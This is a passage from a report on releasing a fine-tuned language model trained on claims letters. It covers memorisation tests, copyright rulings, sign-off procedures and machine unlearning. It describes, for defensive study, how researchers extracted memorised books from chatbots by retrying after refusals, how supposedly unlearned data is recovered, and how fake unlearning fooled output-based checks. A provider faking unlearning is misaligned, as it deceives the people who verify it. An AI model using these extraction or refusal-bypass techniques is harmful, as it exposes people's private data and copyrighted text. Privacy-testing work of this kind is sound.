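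Lawyers may suggest commissioning the tests through them so that legal privilege protects the report from disclosure in a lawsuit. This can keep the findings from people who need them, because sharing the report may end the protection. The data scientists may get only a verbal summary, and the partner firms may get nothing. If the insurer wants to use the report to show an authority that it tested properly, it has to hand the report over.

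Involving lawyers may not keep a test report confidential. In 2020, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to disclose a consultant's report on a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had helped commission it. It is better to write the factual test report as an ordinary business document and keep the lawyers' advice about it separate.

### What model developers publish

An organisation that builds on someone else's model depends on the developer's own reporting, which is uneven.

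| Developer and document | What it gives |
|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 report (2025) | Memorisation rates; no personal information found in memorised outputs |
| Google, Gemma 3 report (2025), open weights | The same |
| Google, Gemma 4 report (2026), open weights | Describes filtering of personal information; no memorisation rate |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card (September 2026) | No section on memorisation, membership inference or model extraction in the table of contents |
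| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card (September 2026) | The section on training data mentions filtering to reduce personal information, without a measured result |

Google's two 2025 reports are the most informative of these. Measuring memorisation was not unusual at the time, and Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 report lists earlier reports that had done so, including a 2024 report on Meta's open-weight Llama models. *Gemini 2.5* describes the rate of personal data in memorised outputs as below its detection thresholds, but a reader still needs to know how many outputs Google checked to use that finding. For example, if 700 outputs had matched training text and Google had found personal information in none of them, the upper bound on the rate would be about 0.4%.

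Anthropic says that it removed duplicates from the training data for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. That should reduce memorisation, but describing a measure is weaker evidence than testing its effect. Anthropic published a newer card, for Mythos 5.2, in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews that card under 37 headings, none of which concerns memorisation, inversion or model extraction. This is only weak evidence about the card's contents, because the review concentrates on what is new.

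Developers may report on model extraction outside their system cards. Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on their defences against distillation in separate posts this year. System cards sometimes mention the subject too. A comment on Hacker News' *System Card* page quotes Anthropic's June card as referring to interventions against "distillation attempts". A buyer should search a developer's other publications before concluding that it has not reported on the subject.

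A developer may have run tests without publishing the results, so if the insurer's base model has no published memorisation rate, the insurer can ask the developer for one. Until the developer answers, the insurer's report should list the base model's training data as untested, and the partner firms should see that entry before they accept the weights.

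## Turning findings into a release decision

The testers complete the insurer's finding record by repeating the membership inference test on the retrained model. The attack flags 30 of 10,000 training letters and 10 of the 10,000 controls. The 95% upper bound on the rate for training letters is about 0.41%, well below the pass level of 1%, but the excess over the controls still corresponds to about 400 of the 200,000 letters. The chief risk officer now has to decide whether the brokers get the weights, a query service or nothing.

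### Comparing the results with the pass levels

The release decision starts with the levels the insurer fixed before testing. Each threat has its own level, and a good result for one can't make up for a bad result for another. The first version of the insurer's model met the level for membership inference even though it would have reproduced diagnoses or settlement sums from about 280 letters.

A release condition counts as passed only when a test shows that the model meets it. The insurer decided at the start that it would not release the weights if testers recovered even one bank account number from them. Nobody has yet tested separately for account numbers, so the insurer doesn't know whether the model meets this condition.

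A model that meets every level may still be unfit for release, because the levels cover only problems someone foresaw. The chief risk officer can refuse such a model without breaking any rule. Releasing a model that has failed a level should require a written exception with reasons.

### Choosing what to do

Fixing the model is usually the best response to a bad result, because it reduces the risk for every form of release. It takes time, though, and requires a new round of tests, since Brännvall and colleagues treat a retrained model as a new release that needs its own assessment.

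Restricting access is quicker, but it helps only if the attacker has to get past the restriction to reach the model. The EDPB notes in Opinion 28/2024 that output controls may make leaks through queries less likely without affecting someone with direct access to the model. Limiting who has access can also help. Under the Opinion, authorities may expect different levels of testing for a public model and for one that only employees can use.

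Delaying a release makes sense when a specific piece of evidence is missing and someone has a date for delivering it. Without a named test and a date, the delay tends to become an unexplained refusal, or to end because people lose patience.

Acceptance is the only option that leaves both the model and its release unchanged. Refusal applies to one version and one form of release, so the team can later propose a different model.

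### Who may accept which risk

A company can accept the risk of a loss to itself, such as the money the insurer would lose if a competitor copied its model. But if the model reveals a claimant's diagnosis, the loss falls on the claimant, who has not agreed to take that risk.

| Remaining risk | Who bears the main loss | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|
| A competitor copies the model through the query service | The insurer | Commercial director up to a fixed sum, chief risk officer above it |
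| The model reveals a claimant's details | The claimant | Head of claims, but only for a remaining risk that the law allows |
| The model reproduces an author's text | The author or publisher | Nobody at the insurer, unless a licence or a legal exception covers the copying |
| The model reveals a partner firm's confidential letters | The partner firm, and any client named in them | The partner firm for its own secrets, but not for its clients' data |

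The law often lets companies impose risks on other people. Data protection law, for example, requires measures in proportion to the risk, so some remaining risk to claimants can be lawful. A memo recording why the insurer believes the risk is lawful doesn't make it lawful, and may later count against the insurer as evidence that managers knew of the problem.

If an organisation's impact assessment shows a high risk to people that it can't reduce, Article 36 of the GDPR requires it to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority can then advise against the plan or prohibit it. Sometimes the people concerned can give permission, for example when a claimant consents or an author grants a licence, but an insurer with 60,000 files will find it difficult to get these permissions after training.

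The commercial director should accept the risk of copying only after the head of claims has dealt with the risk to claimants. A stolen copy of the model may contain claimants' details, so the theft could harm them as well as the insurer.

### Who signs

NIST's Risk Management Framework, the procedure that US federal agencies use to approve their computer systems, is a good model for signing off a release. A senior "authorising official" takes personal responsibility for running a system at an acceptable level of risk. The system's owner prepares a package containing the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports and a dated list of weaknesses still to be fixed. The official then grants or denies authorisation, and may attach conditions.

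Staff can do much of the preparation, but the authorising official can't delegate the decision or the acceptance of risk. If a system handles personal data, the agency's senior privacy official reviews the package before the authorising official decides. An authorisation normally has an end date, unless the agency monitors the system closely enough to review it on a schedule.

The decision rule can follow the EU code of practice for general-purpose models. Companies that sign the code commit to defining acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, usually as measurable tiers of capability. They must leave a safety margin when they compare a model with the criteria, and they may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise, they have to add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, and assess it again. The main weakness is that each company writes its own criteria and applies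 them to its own model. The insurer can copy the procedure, but it needs levels that suit claims letters.

Neither the testers nor the product owner should approve a release alone. Testers know what their attacks found, but not what the release is worth or whether the insurer has a legal basis for it. If they approved the release, they would also be judging whether their own tests were good enough. They might refuse everything, since they would be blamed for a leak but get no credit for a useful product. The product owner has an incentive to approve, because a delay is immediate and visible while a leak may never happen.

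At the insurer, the validation function signs to confirm that the test report is accurate, the head of claims signs for the remaining risk to claimants, and the chief risk officer signs for the release. The head of claims can't give the final approval because the claims department will benefit from the model. The data protection officer's advice belongs in the file, but the officer shouldn't approve the release either, because the GDPR forbids giving them duties that conflict with their advisory role.

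IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* concludes that organisations need a new procedure and a risk assessment template for deciding whether a model is anonymous. The same template can record the release decision. The record should give the reasons for the decision and the best argument for the option the insurer rejected. Conditions need to be specific enough to check, such as "no firm sends more than 100 queries a day" rather than "brokers use the service responsibly". Every acceptance needs an expiry date, after which the service stops unless someone signs again.

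### When a model counts as anonymous in Europe

If a model is anonymous, data protection law no longer applies to it. Under the EDPB's Opinion, a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data directly from it and the chance of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant for every person in the training data. The assessment has to cover all the means that the organisation or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

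The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation explain that "insignificant" doesn't mean zero, but give no figure. One example shows roughly where the threshold might be. In it, someone uses a large employer's data to infer salaries and gets one right, but can only guess which one. The EDPB doesn't consider that technique effective enough to identify anyone. If the technique had reliably identified a single employee, the data as a whole would not have been anonymous.

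The guidelines also weaken several arguments the insurer might make for releasing the weights. A contract that forbids brokers to attack the model doesn't count as a legal prohibition, and can only complement technical measures. The EDPB cautions against relying on the brokers' lack of motivation, because motives are hard to demonstrate and may change. A real legal prohibition carries more weight, unless there is concrete evidence that people are likely to break it. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make identification cheaper and faster.

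Under the draft, brokers who use the model on the insurer's behalf would be assessed from the insurer's perspective, because the insurer gives the instructions. The insurer has the original letters, so it could hardly argue that the model is anonymous for brokers who lack them. Brokers who decide for themselves how to use the model would be assessed from their own perspective, but they have archives full of the insurer's correspondence.

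### Whether any test can show this

A serious objection to the EDPB's standard is that no test seems able to show that a model meets it. The standard covers every individual, but tests get their statistical power from combining many records. Brännvall and colleagues ask what such a test can establish about one person, and leave the question open.

It is hard to rule out a small risk to each claimant by testing. Suppose the insurer repeats its fine-tuning 300 times with one claimant's file included, and an attack never identifies her. The 95% upper bound on the attack's chance of identifying her is still about 1%. If the claimants in all 60,000 files faced a 1% chance, the attack would identify 600 of them on average. Even this large experiment would cover only the attack the testers used.

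The objection is a little weaker than it seems, because the law requires a judgement about likelihood, not proof. Brännvall and colleagues' hospital model, with its few coefficients and several thousand patients, might satisfy a reasonable authority. But the insurer's tests have found leakage, and its model has the capacity to store many letters.

One reply is to train with differential privacy, which limits leakage to any attacker, even one using methods not yet invented. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that a claimant's data was in the training set. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the model could not raise that estimate above about 23%. With ε = 8, the bound is 99.7%, which offers almost no reassurance by itself. Brännvall and colleagues note that a validated attack complements such a guarantee by adding a lower bound on leakage to the guarantee's upper bound.

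The guarantee should treat all data about one claimant as a single unit. If it covered each letter separately with ε = 1, a claimant with twelve letters would have a combined ε of 12. Repeated releases from the same data also add up, so twelve monthly versions, each at ε = 1, could reach the same total.

Differential privacy doesn't settle the legal question, because Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has said which values of ε are small enough. It also reduces accuracy, as it did in VaultGemma, and fine-tuning with it wouldn't protect the people in the base model's training data. Still, it is the only approach that addresses the objection directly and seems the best option for weights that nobody can recall.

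The other reply is to stop claiming that the model is anonymous and treat it as personal data. The insurer then needs a legal basis for using it. One possible basis is "legitimate interest", which requires that the interest be legitimate, that the processing be necessary for it, and that the claimants' interests and rights not outweigh it. The insurer would also have to tell claimants about the processing and respect their right to object.

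Health data makes this harder. The GDPR prohibits processing it unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent or the need to handle a legal claim. The EDPB's Opinion cites an EU Court of Justice ruling that the prohibition covers a whole dataset if a single sensitive item was collected with the rest and can't be separated from it. Handling a claim clearly justifies reading a claimant's medical report, but much less clearly justifies training a model on the report to draft letters to other people. If the lawyers find no exception, refusing the release won't solve the insurer's problem, because the insurer has already used the data for training.

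Treating the model as personal data works fairly well for a query service, because the insurer controls the only copy. It works badly for a weight release, because each of the 40 firms would hold personal data and need its own legal basis or a contract to act for the insurer. Whenever the insurer had to remove someone's data, it would have to ask all 40 to replace their copies.

### Memorised text and copyright

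The base model may have memorised books, articles and songs, and the insurer's own files include doctors' reports and other texts that the insurer didn't write. Courts disagree about what memorising such works means in copyright law.

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German music collecting society sued over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT reproduced. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, describes the judgment of 11 November 2025. The court held that a model which has memorised lyrics contains a copy of them, and that its output is another copy. The court did not need to know what was in the training data, because the answers to simple prompts matched the lyrics closely enough. It also had no matched controls, but a model is much less likely to produce the chorus of a song by chance than a standard sentence from a rejection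 letter.

The court applied German law's exception for text and data mining to preparing training data, but not to the training that followed. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs and ordered it to stop the copying, disclose its related revenue and pay damages. But it noted that responsibility could shift to users who "provoked" the outputs. A leak in response to a plain request may therefore be easier for copyright holders to use in court than one that takes 3,000 carefully designed attempts, so the insurer should record the exact prompts for this reason too.

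The judgment is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026), and the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the appeal as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when the regional court ruled for GEMA again in a case against the music generator Suno, which can also appeal. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) reports that the court found memorised compositions in models stored on German servers and ordered Suno to stop storing the works in its models and to stop offering in Germany the model trained on them.

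These orders are directed at developers, so they don't settle whether an insurer would be liable for hosting someone else's model. Their reasoning could extend to the insurer, since a copy stored in the weights remains there when another company hosts the file. Sending the weights to 40 firms would create 40 more copies. *GEMA v OpenAI* also gives little guidance on removing the lyrics. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court recognised the technical difficulty but left the problem to the provider. The law firm suggests output filters, licences and retraining future versions, but only the filters are quick.

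*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post, argues that the ability to reproduce a work doesn't show that a model stores it in a legally relevant sense. It cites an estimate that language models store about 3.6 bits per weight, so a model with a billion weights could hold around 450 megabytes, far less than its training data. This is a good argument against calling a model a copy of everything it was trained on, but a poor one against the claim that it contains a particular song, because 450 megabytes is enough for over 200,000 lyrics of two kilobytes each. By the same estimate, the insurer's model with 8 billion weights could hold 3.6 gigabytes, nine times the size of all the insurer's letters.

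Two US rulings from June 2025 look more favourable to developers, but neither settled what follows when users can easily obtain memorised text. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, the judge assumed that the models had kept compressed copies of the authors' books and could recite them. He still found the training fair use, a broad exception in US copyright law. The authors did not allege that any infringing text had reached users, and Anthropic had put filters between its models and the public. The judge did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

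In *Kadrey v Meta*, the authors' own expert could not get Meta's Llama models to produce more than 50 words from any of their books, even with prompts designed to extract the text. The judge concluded that Llama could not reproduce enough of the text to matter, and ruled for Meta on the evidence before him. He also wrote that other authors might win with better evidence of harm to the market for their books. But Llama 3.1 70B has memorised large parts of some better-known books, so a case about those books could end differently.

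Bristows reports that the Munich court distinguished both US cases in its Suno judgment because Suno's outputs closely resembled the songs and competed with them, whereas the US authors had shown neither. Days before the first GEMA judgment, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model storing no copies of its training works is not itself an infringing copy. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* contrasts the two outcomes.

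The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled in *Like Company v Google*, a case brought by a Hungarian publisher, but its judgment may settle part of the question. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* reports that the Advocate General, who advises the court, gave an opinion on 3 November 2026 that a chatbot's real-time reuse of press articles may infringe publishers' rights.

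For the insurer, the rulings favour the query service over giving brokers the weights, which would have no filter. A filter on the service would resemble the arrangement in *Bartz* and would help the insurer comply with an order like the one against OpenAI.

### What AI developers' frameworks cover

The insurer can't assume the base model's developer has settled these questions. The leading developers have formal frameworks for deciding whether a model is safe to release, but these focus on dangerous capabilities.

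| Framework | Main risks that trigger safeguards or a review |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misalignment in high-stakes settings |

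None of these versions makes release conditional on a memorisation rate, a model inversion test or a model extraction test. They do call for better protection against theft of the weights as models become more capable. This protects against someone who breaks in and copies the file, but not against someone who queries the model and trains another model on its answers.

Developers deal with model-layer threats in other ways, such as removing duplicates from training data and looking for distillation campaigns. Those measures may be good, but the frameworks don't stop a release if the measures fail. A developer's statement that a model met the developer's safety framework is therefore no evidence about memorisation. Developers revise their frameworks often, so a buyer should check the current version.

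OpenAI's framework is still a useful example of divided responsibility. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee can overrule them.

### The insurer's decision

The chief risk officer refuses to release the weights but approves a small trial of the query service, which may start only after further tests.

There is a reasonable case for releasing the weights. The retrained model reproduced none of 10,000 passages, the brokers are known firms that already handle claims data, and a local copy would let them keep their clients' details on their own machines. Many companies probably release models on weaker evidence.

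The case against release is stronger. Nobody has tested for bank account numbers, which the insurer made an absolute condition. The membership inference result also prevents the insurer from claiming that the model is anonymous, so releasing it would give 40 firms personal data about claimants' health. The insurer could not take the model back if a better attack appeared or a claimant asked for her data to be removed. Delaying release to test for account numbers would be the wrong choice, because the test could remove only the first of these objections. The team would need to train a different model, either with differential privacy for each claimant or on letters with invented names, diagnoses and sums.

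The query service gives the insurer controls that it would lose if it released the weights. The insurer can check every reply against the personal details in its training letters before a broker sees the reply. If a reply contains another claimant's details, the service should draft a new one instead of showing a refusal, because a refusal would confirm that the details were in the training data.

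The trial involves five firms, each limited to 100 queries a day, or about 32,500 replies over 65 working days. Before it starts, the testers will generate 30,000 realistic drafts without the filter. If none contains another claimant's details, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such leaks will be 0.01%, equivalent to about three replies during the trial before filtering. The filter should catch most of these. The insurer is starting small because a service for all 40 firms at 500 queries a day would produce as many replies in less than two days.

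| | Weight release | Query service |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Refused for this version | Approved for a trial with five firms, once the conditions are met |
| Main reasons | Untested account numbers; detectable leakage; health data; no way to recall the file | One copy under the insurer's control; filtered replies; limited queries |
| Conditions | A new application needs a model trained in a different way and a full set of tests | Legal basis confirmed, including the exception for health data; no personal details in 30,000 drafts; no account number recovered by attacks through the service; an alarm on the firms' combined volume |
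| Accepted risk | None | Commercial director accepts copying; head of claims accepts the remaining risk to claimants if the tests succeed |
| Expiry | Not needed | 65 working days after the start |

The commercial director accepts a substantial risk. One firm could use its 6,500 queries to close a little over 60% of the gap between the public base model and the insurer's version, and the five firms together could close more than 80%. The insurer can withstand that loss, and it has a contract with each firm that could copy the model.

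The head of claims has given approval, but it depends on test results that don't exist yet. If a single draft contains a real claimant's diagnosis, the approval lapses and the decision returns to the chief risk officer. The same happens if the lawyers can't find an exception for the health data, however good the test results are.

### How the process breaks down

Release procedures often fail even when everyone appears to be following them, and a common reason is that people set the pass level after seeing the result. Suppose one of the insurer's 30,000 drafts reveals a settlement sum. Somebody will argue that one in 30,000 is an excellent rate and that nobody could have expected zero. That may be true, but people would have been less likely to notice it if the result had been zero.

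Changing a level is sometimes justified. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly announces the adjustment and meets other conditions. The insurer could adopt a similar rule. Whoever changes a level would record the old level, the new one and the reason, and the new level would apply only to a fresh test.

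Exceptions cause trouble when they have no end date. The person who granted one moves to another job, the service keeps running, and the next team assumes that somebody has checked it. Access keys that stop working when the exception expires are safer than a calendar reminder, because access ends even if no one acts. Exceptions also accumulate. If the insurer has accepted five separate risks, each with a 2% chance of causing a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak is almost 10%, which no one may ever have agreed to. The chief risk officer should therefore see the full list of open exceptions before signing another.

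The insurer should work backwards from its slowest test when it schedules the release decision, and announce a launch date only after the chief risk officer has signed. Its strongest membership inference test needs 64 reference models, which will take 16 days to train if each takes six hours on the only available machine. A team that starts the test ten days before the launch will have to either postpone the launch or release the model without the result. By then the brokers will have planned training sessions for their staff, and the pressure to go ahead will be considerable.

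## What reopens the decision after release

Approval for the insurer's trial ends after 65 working days, but some events should reopen the decision sooner. The chief risk officer relied on tests of one version of the model, through one interface, against attackers with a certain amount of information. A change in any of these can make the results outdated.

| Event | Who needs to know | Options with a query service | Options with released weights |
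|---|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a stronger attack | Validation function, head of claims | Run the attack; lower the query limits or suspend the service in the meantime | Run the attack on the insurer's own copy; ask the firms to delete theirs |
| An outsider reports a leak | Head of claims, data protection officer | Reproduce the leak, block it, then retrain | Warn the firms, whose copies have no filter |
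| The team retrains or fine-tunes the model | Validation function, before anyone uses the new version | Keep the old version running until the new one passes | Test the insurer's own new versions; a firm may fine-tune its copy without telling anyone |
| The interface starts to return something different | Validation function, head of claims | Test the change first, or undo it | None, since each firm controls its own software |
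| A data breach gives attackers new information | Data protection officer, chief risk officer; the authority and claimants where the law requires it | Reassess the risk and restrict access | Reassess the risk and warn the firms |
| A claimant asks for erasure | Data protection officer, and any firm that received her data | Retrain without her file | Send a new version and ask every firm to delete the old one |

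The head of claims should be able to suspend the service immediately, but only the chief risk officer should be able to restart it.

### Preparing before release

Suppose a stronger attack appears on day 30 of the trial. By then the five firms have received up to 15,000 replies, and the insurer can stop the remaining 17,500. Brännvall and colleagues note that an attacker can keep old replies and later apply a better attack to them or combine them with newly available data. The insurer should therefore log its replies for a limited period so that it can check those it has already sent.

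If the insurer had released the weights, it could only have asked the 40 firms to delete their copies. Even if each firm had an independent 95% chance of deleting every copy, the chance that all 40 would do so would be about 13%.

Weights therefore have to be protected before they are released, which is why they are tested against a stronger attacker than the insurer expects. The test can assume, for example, that the attacker knows all the training data except the record under attack. No broker knows that much, but the assumption is easy to specify and repeat. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation also require organisations to consider "reasonably foreseeable technological developments". Brännvall and colleagues read this as excluding attacks that nobody could foresee, though they leave the legal question open.

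The insurer must also be able to repeat its tests, so it should keep the test code, the controls and a copy of every model version still in use. It should have access to the training letters for as long as it may lawfully hold them. Contracts with the firms should name a contact for urgent warnings and require each firm to report its own data breaches.

### Retraining and changes to the service

A test after retraining has to cover the old data as well as the new. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a small language model, on text containing email addresses that each appeared once. They saved the model after each tenth of the training and gave every saved version the same 25,000 prompts. Some addresses that the model had not revealed soon after training on them appeared in its output later,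 after it had trained on other people's addresses. Across the experiments, this effect accounted for up to a third of the memorisation.

Shared names were the main cause. When the researchers removed later text that overlapped with 177 of these addresses, the model still produced only 10 of them. If the insurer's model behaves similarly, training on a new claimant's letters could expose an earlier claimant with the same surname.

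Fine-tuning can also make a chatbot output memorised text that it normally does not. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, GPT-4o produced at most 26 matching words in a row from the 81 test books before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the longest run across the three models tested exceeded 460 words. Training only on Haruki Murakami's novels led to the output of text from books by more than 30 other authors, whereas training on machine-written stories had little effect.

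Llama 3.1 405B shows the mechanism more clearly because its developer released versions from before and after chat training. The version from before chat training reproduced the books readily and the chat-trained version hardly at all, but fine-tuning the chat-trained version on Murakami restored most of the recall. Chat training had therefore hidden the memorised text without removing it. Before releasing weights, the insurer should fine-tune a copy on the kind of letters a broker might use and repeat the data extraction test on that copy.

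Small interface changes matter too, even when they look cautious. Ahmed and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes refused to continue a book when they allowed replies of up to 1,000 tokens, but that cutting the maximum to 250 tokens avoided the refusals. A provider that shortens replies to limit leaks should check that its filters still detect the shorter passages.

### New information and the European rules

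A data breach can make a model more dangerous even if the model hasn't changed. In the insurer's latest membership inference test, if an attacker starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that a letter was in the training data, a flag raises that to only about 3%. If the attacker starts at 50%, perhaps because of a stolen customer list, a flag raises it to 75%.

Under paragraph 42 of the EDPB's draft, a security incident may require a new assessment of anonymity, particularly if the old one relied on certain information staying confidential. The affected organisation must then work out whether Articles 33 and 34 of the GDPR apply. Article 33 normally gives an organisation 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Article 34 requires it to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A broker receiving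 another claimant's diagnosis would probably be a breach, but the publication of a new attack would not normally be one in itself.

Paragraph 35 covers slower changes. The likelihood of re-identification usually rises over time, as techniques improve and more information becomes available. Once that likelihood is no longer insignificant, data that was anonymous counts as personal data again, and the organisation is accountable for any processing of it. The draft calls periodic reassessment good practice but sets no interval.

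The insurer already treats its model as personal data, so paragraph 35 wouldn't change the model's status. The paragraph matters more for an organisation such as the hospital with the small regression model. If the hospital published its model as anonymous and someone later found a way to identify a patient, everyone holding a copy could be processing health data without a legal basis.

### What happened after the book study

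The best-documented outside report of memorised text comes from Ahmed and colleagues, who recovered books from four commercial chatbots. In August 2025 they discovered that their method worked. On 9 September they notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and said they would wait 90 days before publishing. They report that all but xAI acknowledged the notice.

On 29 November, the researchers noticed that the Claude 3.7 Sonnet series was no longer available in Claude's user interface. They don't say that their report was the reason. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

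The 90-day wait comes from software security, where a company can usually fix a flaw with an update. Memorised text is harder to fix because it is in the weights. A provider can improve its filters or train the model to refuse, but removing the text may require a new model. The episode shows that an acknowledgement and three months' notice don't guarantee a fix, but it doesn't show whether the providers tried to stop the method and failed, or decided not to try.

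### Handling a report from outside

A leak may be hard to reproduce even when the report of it is correct. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later complied with an identical one. If a leak appears in one attempt out of 20, testers who try ten times have a 60% chance of missing it. They need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it.

The insurer's intake process could work as follows.

1. The insurer publishes a contact address and a secure way to send evidence, since the evidence may include a claimant's details.
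2. A named employee acknowledges the report within two working days and asks for the model version, date, settings, exact prompts and number of attempts.
3. The validation function repeats the procedure on that version, including the failed attempts, and searches the outputs for matches with the training letters. It also checks whether the text came from a connected database.
4. The head of claims decides whether to restrict the service while this work continues. The data protection officer decides whether the insurer must notify anyone.
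5. The insurer tells the reporter what it found and when it expects to have a fix. Before closing the case, the validation function runs the reporter's procedure again, with variations.

The variations matter because an outside report often shows only part of a leak. In their main experiments, Ahmed and colleagues extracted nothing beyond the first chapter of any book from GPT-4.1. They recovered more text by starting again at each chapter and retrying after refusals. A filter that blocks only the reported passage could therefore leave most of the leak in place.

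If firms hold the weights, the insurer should warn them privately before the researcher publishes. A longer wait gives them more time to delete their copies but leaves claimants unaware of the risk for longer, so the insurer and the researcher should agree on a publication date.

### Erasure requests and unlearning

Unlearning means removing a record's influence from a trained model. A claimant who invokes the GDPR's right to erasure might expect this. The right has exceptions, such as when the insurer needs her file to defend a legal claim, but that need is a poor reason to keep the file's influence in a model that drafts letters to other people.

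Whether the right applies to the model itself is disputed. Brännvall and colleagues report that Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that it cannot, because large language models do not store personal data. Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December, a model's status depends instead on how likely it is that personal data can be obtained from it. The EDPB's new draft gives no guidance on duties to erase data. Relying on the Hamburg view seems risky to me for a model that has already reproduced claimants' details.

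Exact unlearning means retraining the model, or at least part of it, without the record. For a large language model, this could mean repeating a very expensive training run. Splitting the model into parts trained on separate data reduces the cost, because only the part trained on the record needs retraining, but it lowers accuracy on complex tasks.

The insurer can rerun its fine-tuning in six hours, but testing is a greater burden. Each of the claimant's letters is also in the training data of about 32 of the 64 reference models, and the insurer would have to delete those models too. Building a full new set takes 16 days. The insurer could handle requests in monthly batches, but this would occupy its only machine for more than half of each month.

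Approximate unlearning avoids most of this work by adjusting the existing model. A common method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by making the correct text less likely. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested five methods that adjust the weights. They invented 400 people with postcodes, blood types, birth years and social insurance numbers, trained a model to memorise these details, then used each method to try to make it forget some of them.

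After one version of gradient ascent, the model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. An attack that considered only letters and digits, and chose the least likely one at each step, still recovered up to 97% of the supposedly forgotten postcodes, because gradient ascent had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the model's ranking. This attack needs the model's probabilities, so it threatens released weights far more than a text-only service. Another recovery technique, storing the weights with less numerical precision, had worked on forgotten facts in earlier research but recovered little here, so resistance to one such technique is weak evidence of removal.

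Someone who sees only a model's outputs also can't reliably tell whether the provider changed the model at all. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built fake unlearning for image classifiers. One version left the model unchanged but recognised queries about the removed images and answered them as the model would answer queries about images it had never seen. The fakes passed output-based checks about 97% of the time. A check that compared the internal activity of the old and new models rejected more than 99% of the fakes, but the verifier needs access to both models and has to trust that the provider actually uses the new one.

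An erasure request concerns one person, so an average result may not show whether that person's data is protected. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) finds that common tests overstate the privacy of approximate unlearning, since attacks tailored to individual records work considerably better. Many of the unlearning methods also increased leakage for people who had not asked for removal.

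Exact unlearning can also harm people whose records remain in the training data, because deleting the most exposed records can expose theirs. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) reports this effect in image classifiers, and Borkar and colleagues found it with email addresses. They removed every address that the model revealed and repeated the fine-tuning, and the model then revealed others. After four rounds no new addresses appeared, but only one set of prompts was used. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Models retrained without any removals revealed fewer new addresses, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the effect.

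The person who asked for removal may also become more exposed if an attacker can compare the old model with the new one. For example, if the mean settlement in 100 files is $5,000 and the mean without one claimant is $4,950, her settlement was $9,950. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) used such comparisons to reconstruct deleted records almost perfectly from linear regression models, which people often consider too simple to leak data. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) reports that, after exact unlearning in language models, an attacker with both versions could extract significantly more of the deleted data than one with the old version alone.

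If the 40 firms had the weights, sending them a corrected version could therefore make matters worse, because any firm that kept the old file could compare the two. With the query service, the insurer holds the only copy and can replace it. When a claimant asks for erasure, the insurer can add her details to the reply filter the same day as a stopgap. It then retrains without her file, tests whether the new model exposes anyone else, and deletes the old version. The GDPR normally allows one month to respond, and up to two more for complex requests, so the insurer has to plan its monthly batches around that deadline.
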